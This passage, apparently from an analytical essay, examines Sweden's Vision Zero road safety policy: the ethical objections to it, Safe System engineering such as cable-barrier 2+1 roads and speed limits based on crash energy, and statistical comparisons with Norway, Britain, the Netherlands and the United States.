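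Another report by Elvik from the same year suggests that the conflict is smaller. It compared five strategies for Norway and found that measures whose benefits exceeded their costs could prevent about 180 road deaths a year (Elvik, 1999). It also found that the country could reduce deaths without spending more on road safety. The two studies are separate, so the difference between 180 and 210 means little, but they suggest that Norway could have prevented most of these deaths without giving up cost-benefit analysis. The more immediate problem was that the authorities had not carried out the measures that passed the cost-benefit test.

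Tingvall answered the economists that the cost of saving a life falls as engineers find new methods. According to the memoir, Sweden's road investments in 1995 cost 3 billion kronor for each life saved per year, and five years later they cost 300 million. If preventing a death is valued at 12.9 million kronor, the earlier investments would have taken about 230 years to repay their cost through lives saved alone, and the later ones about 23. (This leaves out inflation, interest, injuries and shorter journeys, though many of the earlier roads were probably built to shorten journeys.) Tingvall considers the economic theory "falsified". The figures are evidence against the assumption that costs rise steadily, but cheaper methods also allow more projects to pass a cost-benefit test. The fall in cost is therefore a reason to repeat the calculation often and to keep rejected projects under consideration.

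Elvik also argued that the principle has absurd results. If preventing death outranks everything else, a society should choose people by lot and give their organs to patients who need transplants, because each donor could save several others. This objection applies to a rule of minimising deaths by any means, but Tingvall's rule is narrower. It forbids those who run a system from sacrificing its users for somebody else's benefit, as the lottery would.

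These replies do not fully answer the objection. An authority with a fixed road budget can use Vision Zero to decide what to build next, but a government cannot use it to divide money between roads and hospitals. People die when either is underfunded, so a rule against trading lives for other benefits does not settle how much each should get.

### Accepted risks and paternalism

Some critics think that road deaths can be acceptable because people choose to travel. Elvebakk notes that Norwegians die every year while skiing, fishing and swimming, and that hardly anyone demands new regulations as a result. Supporters of Vision Zero prefer to compare roads with railways and airlines. But those are closed systems run by trained professionals, as the Norwegian Motorcycle Union pointed out in 1997, whereas almost anyone can use a road for their own purposes.

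Abebe, Hansson and Edvardsson Björnberg reply that most victims did not want to take a risk. They needed to get somewhere, and the road system available to them was dangerous. Even people who enjoy danger rarely want the harm itself, and a bungee jumper would presumably choose a safer cord if the jump were otherwise the same. Many victims also die because of a risk somebody else took.

Swedish figures from the early 1990s suggest that how far people choose their risk on the road depends on how they travel. Belin and colleagues report 44.6 deaths per billion kilometres for pedestrians and 5.8 for car drivers. Few pedestrians can be said to have chosen that risk, since many are children or have no car. The argument from choice has some force for motorcyclists, whose rate was 77.3, because many of them could have driven instead.

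Motorcycling also raises the charge of paternalism, or restricting people for their own good against their will. Bany (2013), in *Philosophical Considerations on Vision Zero*, quotes Tingvall as saying that "there is no room for motorcycles in Vision Zero" and that people should be kept from taking up motorcycling. Bany also reports that the Swedish critic Ekelund considers forcing people to be more careful than they wish "paternalistic, or even dictatorial".

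The three reviewers answer that the main restrictions protect other people. A speed limit or an alcohol ignition lock keeps a driver from killing somebody else. This defends those two measures well, but the reviewers go too far in concluding that the charge fails altogether. Tingvall and Haworth also want cars that will not run unless the occupants wear seat belts, and a belt mostly protects its wearer. Elvebakk mentions another possible justification, that the public pays for much of the care of injured people, but a strict libertarian would reject that too.

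Still, much of Vision Zero is less intrusive than the policy it replaced. A barrier between lanes protects both careful and careless drivers, and they don't have to change their habits. If a government can either redesign a road or punish more of the people who use it, a critic of paternalism has some reason to prefer the redesign.

### A goal that may never be reached

Other critics find it irrational to adopt a goal that nobody expects to achieve. Rosencrantz, Edvardsson and Hansson (2007), in *Vision Zero – Is it irrational?*, tested the policy against criteria that two of them had developed for goals in general, and concluded that it was not irrational. Rosencrantz (2006), in *Rational policy goals*, explains the reasoning in more detail. On this account, a goal is rational if it helps people achieve or approach it, which requires it to be precise, evaluable, approachable and motivating.

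Vision Zero meets some of the four criteria better than others. It is precise about the direction and the end point but sets no date, so it is never too late to achieve it. Rosencrantz warns that this could lead to stagnation. Sweden's first interim target was to cut annual deaths from 540 to 270 between 1997 and 2007, but 440 people died in 2005. A government that misses such a target can adopt an easier one.

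Progress is also hard to evaluate when deaths and serious injuries move in different directions. By 2006, deaths had fallen since the policy began, but serious injuries were about where they had started, after years well above that level. To judge whether Sweden was closer to its goal, one has to decide how many serious injuries equal one death. One way to decide is to use the monetary values that Vision Zero was meant to set aside.

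Rosencrantz sees the least difficulty with approachability, because a country can get closer to zero without ever reaching it. The same is true of liberty and justice, which politicians pursue without expecting to achieve them fully. *Utopian Goals* (Edvardsson Björnberg, 2008) examines four objections to unreachable goals and offers what its subtitle calls "a cautious defense".

Rosencrantz leaves open the factual question of whether a goal of zero motivates people. Psychologists have found that people generally work harder for harder goals, until the goal looks hopelessly far away. In interviews from the mid-2000s, most of 20 Swedish local politicians responsible for road safety called Vision Zero important but unrealistic. Some thought an impossible vision was pointless, while others thought no other goal was morally acceptable. Elvik found in 1993 that Norwegian counties with very ambitious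 numerical targets improved their accident rates the most. That is encouraging, but those counties may have cared more about safety to begin with, and their targets were more like Sweden's interim targets than like zero.

Tingvall has since suggested that authorities decide in advance how much risk any road design may carry, as European railway regulators do. According to the memoir, the railway limit is a one-in-a-million chance of death over a lifetime. The same limit on roads would allow about 5 deaths a year in the European Union, where about 25,000 people were dying on the roads each year. Setting such a limit is hard to reconcile with the claim that no death is ever acceptable, but it would give engineers a number to design for. Regulators could set similar limits for AI systems.

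### Objections that sympathetic critics accept

Abebe, Hansson and Edvardsson Björnberg favor Vision Zero. Their review appeared in *The Vision Zero Handbook*, which two of them edited with Tingvall and Belin, according to *Publications by Karin Edvardsson Björnberg*, a list from Stockholm's Royal Institute of Technology (KTH). They reject seven of the 13 arguments they examine, including all the objections above except those about precision. The six criticisms they consider useful deserve particular attention because they come from supporters of the policy.

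The reviewers accept two of these criticisms. They agree that Vision Zero needs clearer deadlines and a clearer division of tasks, and that safety work should not ignore minor injuries altogether. A third criticism is about fairness. In New York, which adopted Vision Zero in 2014, critics accused the police of using it to justify a campaign against immigrant delivery workers. In 2017 officers confiscated more than 900 of the workers' electric bicycles, though there was little evidence that these caused serious injuries. The reviewers blame the way the city applied the policy, not the policy itself, but they think any city with a history of discrimination should expect this problem.

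They also accept that annual death counts are a poor measure of the risk of rare disasters, such as a bridge collapse or a tunnel fire. A nuclear plant that protects its workers from falls and burns can still be close to a meltdown, because different precautions prevent the two kinds of accident. This limitation matters much less for ordinary traffic, where crashes are so common that the statistics show most of what is wrong, than for a technology whose worst failures have not happened yet.

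The last two criticisms concern the responsibilities of drivers and designers. Some safety equipment may make drivers less attentive, so the reviewers want planners to consider that risk when they assess a measure. Designers are supposed to bear the ultimate responsibility, but they have few corresponding legal duties. Two Swedish government inquiries recommended binding rules, but very little of what they proposed reached parliament. The reviewers are unsure whether such rules would make roads safer. Tingvall, who originally thought ethical guidelines would be enough, now suggests that the law may have to impose a duty of care on everyone who provides roads, vehicles or transport services.

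## How a Safe System keeps mistakes from killing

In early 1995, shortly before the minister asked about the long-term target, Tingvall passed a meeting room where a researcher was presenting results on roundabouts. Car occupants were more than 90 percent less likely to die at a roundabout than at an ordinary junction, but roundabouts had little or no effect on crashes with minor injuries. They saved lives mainly by making crashes less violent. Tingvall's memoir calls this perhaps the biggest eye-opener of a career in road safety.

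The design method that followed, the Safe System, assumes that people will keep making mistakes and that the human body can withstand only limited force. Tingvall and Haworth compare a crash to a dose of something harmful. If the dose stays below what the body can tolerate, the crash can happen without killing or permanently injuring anyone. Designers can prevent the crashes that would exceed that limit, make them gentler, or protect people so they can withstand more. The idea came from the American injury researcher William Haddon, who had treated injuries as a problem of controlling harmful energy.

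### Energy and speed

A moving object's kinetic energy is half its mass times its speed squared:

E = ½mv²

For a car of 1,500 kg, 50 km/h is 13.9 metres per second and 30 km/h is 8.3, which gives:

at 50 km/h: ½ × 1,500 × 13.9² ≈ 145,000 joules

at 30 km/h: ½ × 1,500 × 8.3² ≈ 52,000 joules

A driver who slows from 50 to 30 km/h cuts the vehicle's speed by 40 percent but its kinetic energy by 64 percent. The percentage is the same for a truck, because mass cancels out. To make such differences visible, the Swedish road administration had the artist Karl Jilg draw speeds as heights. A crash at 50 km/h corresponds to a fall of about 10 metres, and one at 30 km/h to about 3.5 metres.

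Lower speeds make journeys longer. A kilometre takes 72 seconds at 50 km/h and 120 seconds at 30, or two thirds more. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2018), in *Can Roadway Accidents be Eliminated without Compromising Traffic Throughput?*, object to lower speeds for this reason. They work for Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, and would rather have cars brake automatically before a situation becomes dangerous. But two thirds is close to a worst case, because a lower limit doesn't lengthen the time drivers spend in queues or at red lights. Drivers also don't slow down by the full change in the limit. After Swedish towns introduced new limits, average speeds fell by only 2 to 3 km/h from about 43, according to Vadeby, in *Results*, a summary of Swedish evaluations. Such a small drop adds less time to journeys than the simple calculation suggests, but it also improves safety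 less than planners might hope.

How badly someone is hurt in a crash depends on the body's energy and the distance over which it stops. The average force on the body is its energy divided by that distance, so doubling the distance halves the force. Seat belts, air bags, crumpling car fronts and flexible barriers all increase this distance. Braking before the crash reduces the energy. Hard braking takes about 35 km/h off a car's speed every second, so a car travelling at 50 km/h that brakes hard for one second will hit at about 15 km/h. Tingvall estimates that one second of braking adds as much protection as seat belts and stronger car bodies have added together.

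### Speeds that people can survive

Tingvall and Haworth used injury tolerance to work out a maximum speed for each kind of crash that a road makes possible. Their speeds assume well-designed cars in which everyone wears a seat belt. In 2023, Rizzi, Boström and five other safety experts, including Tingvall, proposed new speeds for a future in which every car is at least as safe as a new 2030 model (*Proposed Speed Limits for the 2030 Motor Vehicle*).

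| Possible crash | 1999 speed (km/h) | Proposal for 2030 cars (km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Car hits pedestrian | 30 | 5–7 where they mix, 40 with separate paths and a clear view |
| Car hits side of another car | 50 | 60, or 40 where heavy vehicles cross |
| Head-on crash | 70 | 80 between cars, 50 with heavy vehicles |
| Neither side nor head-on crash possible | 100 or more | 100 or more, with barriers in the middle and at the roadside |

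The 1999 speeds were closer to engineering judgments than to measurements. Rizzi, Boström and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had the data to check them at the time. The older scheme also assumed that a car would crash at its travelling speed, whereas the new one allows for automatic braking. For a head-on crash between two cars, the experts accept an impact at 60 km/h and assume that the brakes will first reduce the speed by 20 km/h, which gives a limit of 80 km/h.

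In the American crash data the experts cite, the risk of serious injury in a head-on crash is 1 percent at 28 km/h, 10 percent at 53 and 50 percent at 76. A smooth curve through those points gives about 36 percent at 70 km/h, the speed the 1999 scheme treated as safe. At 60 km/h it gives about 18 percent, so the new proposal depends on cars becoming much better at protecting people. The experts say they reached their own figures by discussion.

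The figures for pedestrians have changed even more. In 1997 the Swedish case for lower urban speed limits was that about 80 percent of pedestrians hit at 50 km/h would die, compared with 10 percent at 30 km/h, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *Visions, Targets & Strategies* (1997). Both figures were much too high because researchers had used crash data that overrepresented serious injuries and left out many people who survived with bruises.

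Monfort and Mueller (2024) corrected for this problem in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*. They analysed 202 crashes involving people aged 16 or over and weighted them to match the national mix of mild, severe and fatal injuries. The risk of death reached 10 percent at 50 km/h and 50 percent at 68 km/h. In German studies, it had reached 10 percent at 56 km/h. The difference probably comes from the taller vehicles on American roads, since the American result for ordinary cars was close to the German one.

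Serious injuries begin at much lower speeds. In Monfort and Mueller's data, the risk of a serious or fatal injury was 10 percent at 24 km/h and 50 percent at 49 km/h. At 30 km/h, their formulas give a risk of about 1 percent for death and about 16 percent for serious or fatal injury. A limit of 30 km/h therefore prevents nearly all deaths but does not meet Vision Zero's goal, which includes serious injuries. Rizzi, Boström and colleagues now set the acceptable impact speed for pedestrians at zero, because people can be badly hurt when they hit the road surface.

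The corrections weaken the old slogans more than the case for 30 km/h. The relevant measure for choosing a limit is how much the risk changes between speeds, which Kröyer, Jonsson and Varhelyi (2014) proposed describing with a *Relative fatality risk curve*. In German crashes from 1999 to 2007, pedestrians hit at 50 km/h were more than twice as likely to die as those hit at 40 and more than five times as likely as those hit at 30.

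### Cable barriers on rural roads

In the 1990s, Sweden had about 3,700 km of wide two-lane main roads, most of them 13 metres across. Almost 100 people a year died on them, nearly a quarter of all deaths on national roads, according to Carlsson's *Evaluation of 2+1-roads with cable barriers* (2009). Head-on crashes and cars leaving the road caused more than 70 percent of these deaths.

Under the 1999 scheme, drivers on such roads should go no faster than 70 km/h. Building motorways instead would have been slow and expensive. Tingvall's team proposed dividing the existing surface into three lanes, with a narrow steel-cable fence between the two directions. On these "2+1 roads", one direction has two lanes and the other has one, and they swap every one to three kilometres so that everybody can overtake.

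Only 0.3 percent of the people who lived near the trial road, outside the city of Gävle, were in favour of it, and Tingvall had to bring in a retired engineer to lead the project because nobody at the agency would. The road opened in June 1998. Within weeks several drivers had hit the cables without injury, and one of them gave the agency a cake in thanks. A year later more than 80 percent of Swedes wanted more roads like it.

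Vadeby's summary of Carlsson's evaluation reports that deaths fell by 77 percent, while the total number of injury crashes barely changed. Deaths and serious injuries together fell by 63 percent where the limit was 90 km/h and by 51 percent where it was 110 km/h. Carlsson compared the rebuilt roads with the normal rates for their type, not with their own worst years, so regression to the mean is unlikely to explain much of the decline.

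The cable itself seems to matter a great deal. Some roads got the three lanes but only a painted line between the two directions. *Swedish 2+1*, a case study by the international road-rating charity iRAP, reproduces Carlsson's results for both designs. At 90 km/h, deaths and serious injuries were 31 percent below normal with paint and 63 percent below normal with cables. The roads may have differed in other ways, but it is hard to think of another difference large enough to explain the gap.

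Engineers later widened some narrower roads from 9 metres and added cable barriers, and the authorities raised the speed limit there from 90 to 100 km/h. Deaths and serious injuries still fell by half, and the results were very similar after correcting for regression to the mean. Vadeby cautions that the follow-up was short and the numbers small.

The number of lives saved is less certain than the 77 percent reduction. *Road Safety Thematic Report* (Aarts, 2023), a review for the European Commission, cites an estimate that 4,000 km of these roads save 100 lives a year. But 100 people a year used to die on the original 3,700 km, and a 77 percent reduction would save about 77 of them. Without barriers, however, deaths would have risen as traffic grew.

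Motorcyclists feared that the cables would injure them, but the Swedish Transport Administration reported in 2019 that their risk of death or serious injury was 40 to 50 percent lower on 2+1 roads with cables. With this design, the road carries about 15 percent less traffic at its busiest, and pedestrians and cyclists need another route. Eveby and Håkansson (2024) admit in *Revisiting What Sweden Means by Vision Zero* that planners sometimes neglect to provide one.

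### Roundabouts, cameras and belt reminders

At a junction with traffic lights, safety depends on every driver stopping at red. A driver who misses the light may hit another car at full speed in the side, where its occupants have the least protection. A roundabout forces everyone to slow down and turn, so any collisions happen at lower speeds and shallower angles. Drivers may have more minor collisions there than at traffic lights. Tingvall and Haworth accept this, arguing that a junction is safe if no possible crash there causes lasting harm.

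Eveby and Håkansson note that engineers who design for safety often build smaller, tighter roundabouts than those who want cars to pass through easily.

Sweden's speed cameras are meant to slow drivers down rather than catch them. Signs warn drivers about each camera, and fewer than 5 percent of vehicles exceed the limit as they pass one. Vadeby reports that average speeds on roads with cameras fell by 4.3 percent and deaths by 30 percent. The energy of a car travelling at the average speed fell by only about 8 percent:

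1 − 0.957² ≈ 0.08

Deaths fell partly because the fastest drivers, who were the most likely to kill someone, slowed down the most. But Sweden puts cameras on its most dangerous roads, so some of the fall may be regression to the mean if the evaluation did not correct for it.

Changes to speed limits have both reduced and increased harm. In 2008 and 2009 the authorities lowered limits on many poorly protected rural roads and raised them on some of the best motorways. About 14 fewer people died each year on roads where the limit fell from 90 to 80 km/h, while about 15 more people a year were seriously injured on motorways where it rose from 110 to 120 km/h.

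In the mid-1990s, only about 40 percent of the car occupants who died in Sweden had been wearing a seat belt, although most car occupants wore one. A group of researchers, officials, insurers and manufacturers found that most people who didn't wear belts approved of them, so another information campaign would have achieved little. The group instead wrote a specification for a device that keeps reminding people to buckle up. Euro NCAP, the programme that publishes crash-test ratings for new cars in Europe, then included the device in its scoring, and it is now standard in most models.

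Krafft and colleagues (2006) studied about 3,000 Swedish drivers. Belt use was 82.3 percent in cars without a reminder, 93.0 percent with a mild one and 98.9 percent with a full one. The share of unbelted drivers was therefore about 94 percent lower with a full reminder than with none. Lie and colleagues (2008) found belt use of 85.8 percent without reminders and 97.5 percent with them. Cars with reminders were newer, and their owners may have been more careful to begin with, but drivers with mild reminders fell in between in the 2006 study, as one would expect if the reminders themselves increase belt use.

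### What system designers have to do

Under Vision Zero, system designers must act when road users break the rules. A court can still punish a drunk driver, but the road authority and the carmaker must separately ask what would have kept the crash from killing anyone.

Tingvall describes a crash near Stockholm in which five young people died. Their car had probably skidded on water before it hit the concrete base of a lamp post beside one of the country's busiest roads. Nobody had broken a rule by putting the base there. The agency's regional director wanted to install an identical one in the same place, fearing that leaving it out would look like an admission of guilt and distress the staff. Tingvall objected, and the agency dropped the plan.

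Designers have few legal duties, but an international convention on road traffic requires drivers to be able to stop within the distance they can see and before any foreseeable obstacle. Tingvall considers this impossible, especially as drivers must also avoid holding up other traffic. Road authorities have no comparable duty to protect pedestrians or cyclists.

Designers have also used their power as customers. The Swedish road administration decided to buy and rent only cars with top safety ratings, and many other organisations copied its requirements. This encouraged carmakers to improve their cars without waiting for a new regulation.

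Investigators who studied fatal crashes in Sweden from 2016 to 2018 attributed up to 69 percent of the deaths to a mismatch between the force of the crash and the protection people had, which suggests how much of the problem designers can address. Up to 26 percent of the victims would have survived with a seat belt or helmet, and up to 18 percent had deliberately taken extreme risks, usually by driving far too fast. Rizzi, Fredriksson and Krafft (2023), in *Government Status Report, Sweden 2023*, conclude that serious violations are a limited problem. That conclusion depends partly on the investigators' decision to count minor speeding as a mistake. Someone who considers it a choice would hold drivers responsible for more of these deaths.

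### Acting before the deaths

A road authority that waits for deaths to reveal a fault may wait a long time, especially in a country with few road deaths. Aarts points out that crash clusters in such countries move around the road network from year to year. Sweden therefore also tracks leading indicators, which are measurable conditions that make deaths more or less likely. Officials set a target for each indicator and discuss progress with the police, local authorities and others at annual results conferences. The Swedish Transport Administration's *Vision Zero and ways to work* calls this management by objectives.

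| Indicator | 2020 | Needed for the 2030 targets |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic within the speed limit, national roads | 49% | 80% |
| Traffic on divided roads, where the limit is 80 km/h or more | 65% | 70% |
| Pedestrian and cycle crossings of at least medium safety, national roads | 60% | 80% |
| Car occupants wearing seat belts | 97.9% | 99.5% |
| Cyclists wearing helmets | 47% | 80% |
| New cars sold with five stars from Euro NCAP | 89% | 90% |

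The targets come from a forecast. Analysts studied the records of each recent fatal crash and judged whether future cars and roads would prevent it. They predicted about 185 deaths in 2030 if Sweden did only what it had already planned, compared with a target of no more than 133. Raising compliance with speed limits to 80 percent would reduce the figure to 155, and better roads would reduce it to 130. An official who sees that compliance has stayed near 49 percent can therefore tell years in advance that Sweden may miss the target.

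This is the most anticipatory part of the Swedish system, but it relies on records of past deaths. The analysts needed detailed records of fatal crashes to estimate how many lives greater compliance might save. Those records are a poor guide to new kinds of crash, such as those that automated vehicles might cause, and the analysts left such vehicles out.

Indicators help only if somebody acts on them. More than twenty years after Sweden adopted Vision Zero, half the traffic on its national roads was still breaking the speed limit. In its 2023 review, the Transport Administration judged that the 2030 targets would be hard to meet and asked for immediate work on speed, barriers, junctions, crossings and helmets. The warning came early enough to be useful, but several remedies require money or political decisions that the agency does not control.

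The forecast also shows a limit of the method. Rizzi, Fredriksson and Krafft describe a Sweden in 2050 with every known measure in place, where all drivers are sober and obey the speed limit and everyone wears a belt or helmet. About 35 people a year would still die on its roads. Making roads as safe as trains would mean about five deaths a year, and nobody yet knows how to prevent the other 30.

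### Does forgiving design make drivers careless?

When Tingvall first proposed moving responsibility from road users to designers, many people worried that drivers would lose their sense of responsibility. Peltzman had made a similar argument about American cars.

The 2+1 roads provide a good test, because drivers can see the barrier. Average car speeds rose by about 2 km/h where the limit was 90, which is some evidence of more confident driving. But that increase adds only about 4.5 percent to a car's kinetic energy, and deaths fell by 77 percent. Drivers hit the cables fairly often, but they may be no less careful than before. A car that drifts across the centre line now hits a cable even when nobody is coming the other way, whereas before the barrier the driver might have steered back without anyone noticing.

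A roundabout leaves drivers even less opportunity to trade safety for speed, because anyone who enters too fast cannot make the turn. Cameras and speed bumps also slow drivers directly. The Safe System therefore limits the main way drivers could cancel out its benefits, as long as the authorities actually control speed.

The objection is much stronger against an older kind of forgiving road. Engineers once made roads wider and straighter to give drivers room to correct small mistakes. This can reduce the number of crashes, but it doesn't limit their energy, and drivers also go faster, so the remaining crashes are more violent. Sweden built its 13-metre-wide roads on this principle in the 1970s and 1980s, and Tingvall calls the resulting deaths and injuries "horrific".

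The problem is harder with driver-assistance systems, because a driver who trusts a car to stay in its lane may look at the road less. The success of barriers is little evidence of whether this happens. Rizzi, Boström and colleagues would stop drivers from overriding the 2030 car's speed control but let them override its steering assistance, so drivers' attention would still matter. Sweden's indicators for 2020 to 2030 cover speed, belts, helmets and sobriety, but none measures whether drivers pay attention.

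## Did Vision Zero save more lives than incremental regulation?

In 2025, 203 people died on Sweden's roads, the fewest since the end of the Second World War, according to the official statistics in Trafikanalys' *Vägtrafikskador 2025* (2026). About 540 had died in 1997, when parliament adopted Vision Zero. But roads became safer in most rich countries over the same years, including some that had no goal of zero deaths. Whether the policy saved lives depends on how many people would have died in Sweden under incremental regulation. That number can only be estimated, and the available comparisons give very different answers.

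### Five countries since 1997

The United States relied mainly on incremental vehicle rules. Norway adopted a version of Vision Zero in the early 2000s, and the Netherlands had its Sustainable Safety programme. Great Britain had numerical targets for part of the period but no national goal of zero until 2026.

| Country | Deaths, 1997 | Deaths, 2025 | Change | Deaths per 100,000 people, 2024 | Deaths per billion vehicle-km, 2024 |
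|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 540 | 203 | −62% | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Norway | 300 | 111 | −63% | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Great Britain | 3,600 | 1,538 | −57% | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Netherlands | 1,200 | 675 (2024) | −44% | 3.8 | 4.9 |
| United States | 42,000 | 36,640 | −13% | 11.6 | 7.4 |

The 1997 counts are rounded official figures. The American count for 2025 is an estimate from NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), and the British count is the final figure as reported by the research company TRL (2026). The rates come from the International Transport Forum's yearly comparison, *Road Safety Annual Report 2025* (2025), or are calculated from official counts of deaths, people and traffic.

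Sweden and Norway had the lowest road death rates in Europe in 2025, at 19 deaths per million people each, compared with 43 across all the countries covered, according to final European Commission figures in Daily Baltic's *Estonia had Europe’s sixth-lowest road death rate in 2025* (2026). The United States had about 107.

Part of the American gap comes from how far Americans drive. Deaths per person equal the distance driven per person multiplied by the deaths per kilometre. For 2024 this gives:

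Sweden: 7,800 km per person × 2.6 deaths per billion km ≈ 20 deaths per million people

United States: 15,700 km per person × 7.4 deaths per billion km ≈ 116 deaths per million people

Americans drive about twice as far as Swedes, and each kilometre is nearly three times as deadly. Safer cars and roads can reduce deaths per kilometre. How far people drive depends more on how towns are laid out and whether there are other ways to travel, and American vehicle standards and Swedish barriers do little to change either.

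The American death rate per mile has also stopped improving. It was 1.08 per 100 million miles in 2014, rose to 1.38 in 2021 and fell to 1.10 in 2025. In Sweden, deaths fell by more than 20 percent between 2015 and 2025, according to ETSC's *Ranking EU Progress on Road Safety* (2026). Less driving explains little of this drop, since Swedish traffic in 2024 was only about 1 percent below its average for 2017 to 2019.

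The Swedish and British results are close enough that differences in counting matter. Sweden has systematically left suicides out of its total since 2010. There were 21 in 2024, fewer than usual, according to Trafikverket's *Kort sammanfattning av Analysrapporten 2024* (2025), a summary of the Swedish Transport Administration's yearly review. Adding 21 to the 2025 count shrinks the fall since 1997 from 62 percent to about 59, very near the British figure.

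The Dutch figures are harder to interpret. The European Commission reports 34 road deaths per million people in the Netherlands for 2025, but the ITF's 2024 count of 675, which does not depend on police reports, works out to about 38 per million. The rate per vehicle-kilometre, however, makes Dutch roads look more dangerous than they are, because it counts cyclists' deaths but not the distance people cycle.

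### Great Britain without a national zero goal

Great Britain is the most useful comparison with Sweden because both countries started with roughly 6 road deaths per 100,000 people in 1997, while the United States had about 16.

For nearly the whole period, Great Britain as a whole had no goal of zero road deaths and serious injuries. The Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents' *Local delivery of road safety* states that England had not adopted Vision Zero nationally, although some regions were moving towards a Safe System. By contrast, Transport Scotland's *A Vision for Scotland*, part of a plan to 2030, calls any death or serious injury on the roads "unacceptable and unethical" and makes Vision Zero a long-term aspiration. London launched its first Vision Zero plan in 2018 and aims to reach zero by 2041, according to the Mayor of London's *Vision Zero action plan 2*.

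The national government followed on 7 January 2026. Wheels Alive's *UK government publishes long awaited road safety strategy* reports that the strategy includes the Safe System approach and a new long-term ambition that nobody should die or be seriously injured on British roads. The Department for Transport's *Road Safety Strategy* also sets a target of cutting the number of people killed or seriously injured by 65 percent by 2035. The walking charity Living Streets welcomed much of the strategy in *The vision should be for zero people to lose their lives*, but wanted a commitment to reach zero deaths by 2050.

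Until 2025, Great Britain reduced its road deaths by nearly as large a share as Sweden did, without a national goal of zero. Britain is an imperfect control, because Scotland and London had such goals for some of the time. British engineers had also used roundabouts and speed cameras for years, so the country was applying parts of Vision Zero's design method without adopting its philosophy.

Dollimore (2026) writes in *Road safety reboot* that British road casualties fell by nearly 50 percent between 1997 and 2010, when the government had ambitious numerical targets. The government scrapped those targets in 2011, according to Cycling UK's *A new era for road safety*, and deaths then fell much more slowly. Highways' *Government releases national road safety strategy* reports that officials have conceded 22 European countries made more progress than Britain over the past decade.

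The campaign group Cycling UK links the slowdown to the loss of the targets. RoSPA points out that the slowdown also coincided with cuts to local transport funding in England between 2010 and 2019. Because the two changes came close together, we cannot use the British record to separate their effects. But the lack of a zero goal is a poor explanation, since Great Britain had no such goal before the slowdown either.

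### Why the totals do not settle the question

The number of lives one credits to Vision Zero depends heavily on the country one compares Sweden with. Suppose that Swedish deaths had changed by the same percentage as another country's since 1997. The expected number for 2025 would then be:

at the British rate: 540 × (1,538 / 3,600) ≈ 231

at the Dutch rate: 540 × (675 / 1,200) ≈ 304

at the American rate: 540 × (36,640 / 42,000) ≈ 471

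Since 203 people died, Vision Zero would be saving about 28, 101 or 268 lives a year. A comparison with Norway gives roughly zero, though Norway has a similar policy. Each number assumes that Sweden would otherwise have followed the other country's path, so none is a proper estimate. The American comparison is the least convincing, because Americans drive farther and in larger vehicles, and their death rate was already more than twice Sweden's before Vision Zero.

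Sweden's own trend in road deaths doesn't settle the question either. Deaths had already fallen by about 5 percent a year before parliament's vote, from about 770 in 1990 to 540 in 1997. A deep recession probably helped by reducing driving. Deaths fell by only about 2.5 percent a year in the eight years after the vote, to 440, and then by nearly 4 percent a year from 2005 to 2025.

Vision Zero's slow start is consistent with two explanations. Supporters can point out that a country needs years to rebuild its roads, but stability control and stronger car bodies were also spreading through the Swedish fleet in the later years.

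Safer cars make the effect of Vision Zero harder to isolate. Carmakers sell the same models across Europe, so Sweden benefited from vehicle rules and crash tests developed elsewhere, and some of its fall in deaths would have happened without Vision Zero. But Swedish work also made cars safer in other countries. The Swedish seat belt reminder, for example, reached British and Norwegian buyers through the European crash-test ratings. To the extent that Vision Zero contributed to such improvements, comparing Sweden with its neighbours understates what it achieved.

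Countries also choose whether to adopt a policy like Vision Zero. In Sweden, every party in parliament voted for it. A country with that much agreement about road safety would probably have done more than most to reduce road deaths, whatever it called its policy.

Counts of lives saved are also a poor way to compare the two regimes. Kahane's American total compares modern cars with those of 1960, so it can't show which kind of policy works better. The United States also has about thirty times as many people as Sweden, so the two countries' raw totals aren't comparable. Sweden kept its vehicle regulations after 1997, so its record reflects both Vision Zero and incremental rules.

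### What Norwegian data can add

A more direct approach is to check whether casualties fell within one country as it applied more of the Safe System. Elvik and Nævestad (2023), in *Does empirical evidence support the effectiveness of the Safe System approach*, did this for Norway. They defined the main elements of the Safe System in simple, measurable terms, then related changes in those elements to the yearly number of people killed or seriously injured.

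They used negative binomial regression, a statistical method for counts that vary more than pure chance would make them. In its usual form, the model is:

expected casualties = exp(a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Each x is a measured variable, such as an element of the Safe System, and each b describes how strongly that variable is associated with the number of casualties. If b were −0.1, one more unit of x would be associated with about 10 percent fewer casualties, because exp(−0.1) is about 0.90. The model does not establish whether x caused the difference.

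The results broadly matched what the theory predicts, but Elvik and Nævestad say their models "do not support a causal interpretation of the findings". They argue that a causal explanation would become plausible, though still open to dispute, if other researchers found the same patterns in other data. They also conclude that the Safe System has "highly likely" made Norwegian roads safer than they would otherwise have become.

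That conclusion goes further than the regression alone can support. There is only one Norwegian record to analyze, and in most countries roads, cars and medical care improve gradually over the same years, so a model of yearly totals will have trouble separating their effects. The conclusion is more reasonable when combined with evidence on individual measures, such as Swedish cable barriers, where researchers could compare roads with and without the measure.

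Elvik and Høye (2022), in *Explaining the decline in fatal and serious injuries in Norway 2000-2019*, tried to divide the Norwegian improvement among its causes. Deaths fell by 68.6 percent over those years, according to a trend line, and the number of people killed or seriously injured fell by 54.1 percent. For each factor, Elvik and Høye asked how many casualties there would have been without it. In 2010 the trend line gave 982 people killed or seriously injured. They estimated that there would have been 1,059 without safety improvements to the roads:

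982 / 1,059 = 0.927

By 2010, in other words, those improvements had cut the total by about 7 percent.

Adding up several factors is harder, because two measures may each get credit for preventing the same injury. Elvik and Høye illustrate this with three measures that would leave 90, 80 and 70 percent of casualties if each acted alone. If their effects are independent, the combined reduction is 49.6 percent:

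1 − (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7) = 0.496

If the most effective measure makes the others somewhat less effective, the reduction is 38.1 percent. A still more cautious assumption gives 31.9 percent. Elvik and Høye used the middle assumption for their main breakdown. The choice of assumption changes the estimate a good deal, and the accident data do not determine which one is right.

The measured factors together explained 59 percent of the decline. Lower average speeds contributed most, followed by better roads and safer cars, but no single factor dominated. Speed and road design are central to the Safe System. Norway imports its cars, however, so it would have received most of the vehicle improvements under almost any policy. Some of the apparent fall in serious injuries may also have come from less complete reporting. Elvik and Høye warn that their estimates are "educated guesses, at best", because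 nobody can rerun history without one of the factors.

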